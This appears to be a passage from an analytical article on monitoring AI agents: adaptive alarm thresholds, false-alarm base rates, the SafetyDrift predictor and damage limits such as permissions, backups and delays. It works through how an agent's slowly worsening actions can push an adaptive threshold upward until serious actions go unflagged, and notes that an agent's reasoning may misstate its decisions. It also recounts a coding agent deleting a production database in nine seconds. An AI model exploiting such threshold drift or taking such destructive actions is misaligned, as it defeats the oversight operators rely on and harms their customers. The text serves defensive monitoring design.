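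These methods are still in use. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses SPOT to turn anomaly scores into alarms and adds a factor that raises or lowers the threshold. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes DSPOT as only slightly relaxing the assumption that the distribution doesn't change.

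### How an adaptive threshold can accept gradual worsening

An adaptive threshold may stop raising alarms about behaviour that gets worse slowly. In SPOT, this can happen because the algorithm refits the alarm threshold using values just below it, which pushes the threshold up.

Suppose SPOT has calibrated on 1,000 risk scores, 20 of them above t = 10, with an average excess of 5. Assume for simplicity that ξ is always zero. With q at 1 in 10,000, the alarm threshold is

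z = 10 + 5 × ln(20/(1,000 × 0.0001)) ≈ 36.5.

The agent now takes 20 actions that each score 36. None of them raises an alarm, and SPOT adds them all to the fit. This raises the average excess to 15.5 and the alarm threshold to about 103. An action that scores 100 would have raised an alarm before these 20 actions but no longer does.

DSPOT can miss a steady rise in the score because it applies its threshold to the difference between the current score and a moving average. If the score rises by c with every action, the average of the previous d scores lags behind the current one by c(d + 1)/2. With d = 450 and a rise of 0.01 per action, the difference stays at about 2.3, even after 10,000 actions have raised the score by 100.

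Siffer and colleagues ran DSPOT on a satellite's magnetic field measurements, in which upward peaks became rare about halfway through. The upper threshold stayed high because DSPOT keeps a record of every peak, so they suggest keeping only the most recent ones. For an agent that is slowly getting worse, however, this would make detection even harder, because the record of its earlier, safer behaviour would disappear sooner.

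An operator can limit the damage by adding a fixed threshold that no data can raise, or by comparing the current tail with a frozen record from the day the agent was approved. RiskGate lets its automatic controller tighten thresholds, but only people can loosen them. These safeguards produce a growing number of false alarms if the agent's normal work changes for good reasons.

### False alarms when catastrophes are rare

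Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if catastrophic actions are rare enough. Let π be the share of actions that are catastrophic, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless actions that raise a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)].

Suppose agents take 100 million actions a day, 10 of them catastrophic, and a monitor flags 99% of the catastrophic actions and 0.1% of the others. It catches 9.9 of the 10 on average but also raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 10,000 is genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10 million.

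A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose a slower, more careful model examines every alarm, confirming 90% of the genuine ones and dismissing 99% of the false ones. Another option is to monitor only gated actions, such as deletions, payments and permission changes. Suppose these make up 100,000 of the day's actions and include all 10 catastrophic ones.

| Monitor | False alarms a day | Catastrophic actions caught | Genuine alarms |
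|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all actions | 100,000 | 9.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two checks on all actions | 1,000 | 8.9 | 1 in 113 |
| One check on gated actions | 100 | 9.9 | 1 in 11 |
| Two checks on gated actions | 1 | 8.9 | 9 in 10 |

Both improvements depend on assumptions that may fail. The second check is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first, for example because both rely on a log that records the wrong environment. If it dismissed only half of the false alarms, 50,000 would remain. A gate misses any catastrophic action that isn't on its list. For example, an agent can destroy a table by overwriting it with blanks, which may count as a write rather than a deletion. If 2 of the 10 catastrophic actions are of this kind, one check on gated actions catches 7.9 of the 10.

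Gating still looks like the better first step because it cuts false alarms a thousandfold here without a more accurate model. The operator can also test the list by asking which commands could cause a given loss.

A monitor can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. If a review takes a minute and costs $1, the 100,000 alarms from a single check on all actions cost $100,000 a day. If each catastrophe costs $10 million, catching 9.9 of them saves $99 million. But the reviews would take about 208 people working eight hours each, and someone who has dismissed 10,000 alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones.

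With so many false alarms, a system that adjusts its own thresholds can learn to stop raising alarms. RiskGate adjusts its thresholds by trial and error, using a reward of 1.5 for stopping something harmful, 0.5 for letting something harmless through, −1 for a miss and −2 for a false alarm. Blocking an action instead of allowing it gains 2.5 points if the action is harmful and loses 2.5 if it is harmless, so extra alarms increase the total reward only if more than half of them are genuine. The monitor that catches 9.9 catastrophes a day would gain about 25 points from them and lose about 250,000 from false alarms, so the system would learn to raise its threshold until the alarms stopped. These rewards may suit everyday anomalies, but they don't suit actions that cause a loss of $10 million.

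Checking in two stages also saves computing. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic reduced the extra computing for its classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, from 23% to about 1%. A light check covers all traffic, and a heavier one examines only what the light check flags. But a catastrophic action that the light check misses never reaches the heavier one, so the light check should have a very low miss rate, even if that means many false alarms.

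Monitors for agents have false-alarm rates much higher than 0.1%. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested monitors that take microseconds per step and are trained only on healthy runs. On 2,823 real agent runs, the best version detected 71% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. These were common failures, such as getting stuck in a loop or making up results. If the 100 million daily actions came from a million tasks, 10 of them catastrophic, a monitor with the same error rates would catch about 7 of the 10 and raise 50,000 false alarms.

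### Predicting harm within a task

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to warn of harm several steps before it happens. Their example is an agent that reads confidential customer records, saves a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step may look acceptable, but together they leak data.

SafetyDrift tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Twelve rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has seen sensitive data and then does something irreversible over a network counts as violated and stays at that level.

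Dhodapkar and Pishori use recorded tasks to estimate the probability of moving from each level to every other in one step. Raising the table of these probabilities to the power h gives the probability of a violation within h steps. The monitor looks up this probability for the agent's current level and type of task, and raises an alarm if it is too high. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from every level.

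Claude Sonnet carried out 40 simulated tasks several times each. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 of the 357 recordings to build the monitor and the other 72 to test it. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% (30–60) | 55.9% (39–71) |
| Language model judging each step | 52.6% (37–68) | 38.2% (24–55) |
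| The same, shown three recent steps | 57.9% (42–72) | 47.1% (31–63) |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% (83–99) | 11.8% (5–27) |

SafetyDrift raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, which would leave time to stop the agent. The confidence intervals are wide because the test contained only 38 violations and 34 safe recordings.

A bigger problem is that the type of task almost determines whether a recording ends in a violation. All 100 communication recordings did, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling ones, but only 6 of the 157 technical ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept these proportions in the test. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start, and no technical task, would have caught about 36 of the 38 violations and raised about 4 false alarms among the 34 safe recordings. Those rates, 94.7% and 11.8%, are the same as SafetyDrift's. So the test doesn't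 show that tracking the agent's steps adds anything to knowing the type of task.

The labels are also flawed because they depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote. An agent that removed all the private details before sending an email still counts as having leaked data.

In testing, 36 of SafetyDrift's 40 alarms were correct because more than half of the recordings contained a violation. At the same error rates, a million tasks with 10 violations would produce about 118,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 correct ones.

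A probability threshold could also miss a case like PocketOS. The best results came with alarm thresholds of 40% to 50%, but the estimated chance of a violation in a technical task never reached 5%, so the monitor would not have raised an alarm when a coding agent found a stray access token. Weighting the probability of a violation by its severity would change that, since a 1% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000, more than enough to justify asking a person.

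### Limiting the damage

Detection after the fact can still help when harm is ongoing. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone noticed. Catching it sooner would have reduced the exposure. Late detection also helps when the same fault would recur, because an operator who discovers the first deleted database can stop the other agents before they delete more.

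An alarm can't undo an irreversible action once it is complete. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A monitor that read the log once a minute would most likely have reported it after the volume was gone, and even an immediate alarm would have left a person almost no time to react. Operators have to block such commands before they run or make their effects reversible.

Permissions can block catastrophic actions. If Railway's system had accepted PocketOS's token only for managing web domains, the deletion would have failed however the agent behaved. Withholding a permission also produces no false alarms, though it prevents legitimate uses.

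*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* proposes five levels of authority for agents, ranging from human review of every output to human checks only afterwards. The highest level is only for well-understood areas with a low risk of catastrophe. A good record doesn't automatically move an agent up a level. The rule of three supports this, since even a long clean record can't rule out rare failures.

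Delaying irreversible actions gives people time to notice mistakes. If a hosting company keeps deleted volumes for two days before erasing them, someone can restore a volume that an agent deleted by mistake and end the outage. PocketOS's customers discovered the missing reservations the next morning, which would have been within that window. The agent must not be able to skip the waiting period. Delays work less well for actions whose value depends on speed, such as trades.

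Backups can reduce the expected loss much as a good monitor does. Suppose a deletion costs $10 million without a backup and $20,000 with one, and the backup works 99% of the time. The expected loss per attempted deletion is 0.99 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $10 million, or about $120,000. With no backups but a monitor that stops 99% of deletions before they run, the expected loss is $100,000. With both, it is about $1,200 if the monitor and the backup fail independently, which they may not. If the same token can delete the database and its backups, one mistake can destroy both, as Crane at first believed had happened to PocketOS.

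Backups and monitors make the $10 million loss rarer but no smaller. A hard limit can reduce the largest possible loss. Capping an agent's spending at $5,000 a day and restricting it to one customer's data limits how much it can spend and expose, whether the cause is a mistake, an attack or something nobody has thought of. A company with many such agents also needs a limit for the whole fleet.

Even with such limits in place, monitoring can catch harm that nobody thought to limit, such as an agent sending a customer false legal advice using only permissions it needs for its job. Some people argue that the limits make monitoring unnecessary, and Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits work only against failures that someone has predicted, while monitoring can catch the others. Their claim is too strong for a spending limit, which works even if nobody knows why the agent overspends.

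Monitoring also becomes less reliable if the agent, or someone who controls it, tries to avoid detection. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it made its decision, and that someone who knew the approved pattern could stay close to it while causing harm. Any score based on the agent's self-reports has the same weaknesses. An operator can reduce this risk by scoring commands at the gateway, where the agent can't edit the record, and by having a separate system enforce the permissions and spending limits.
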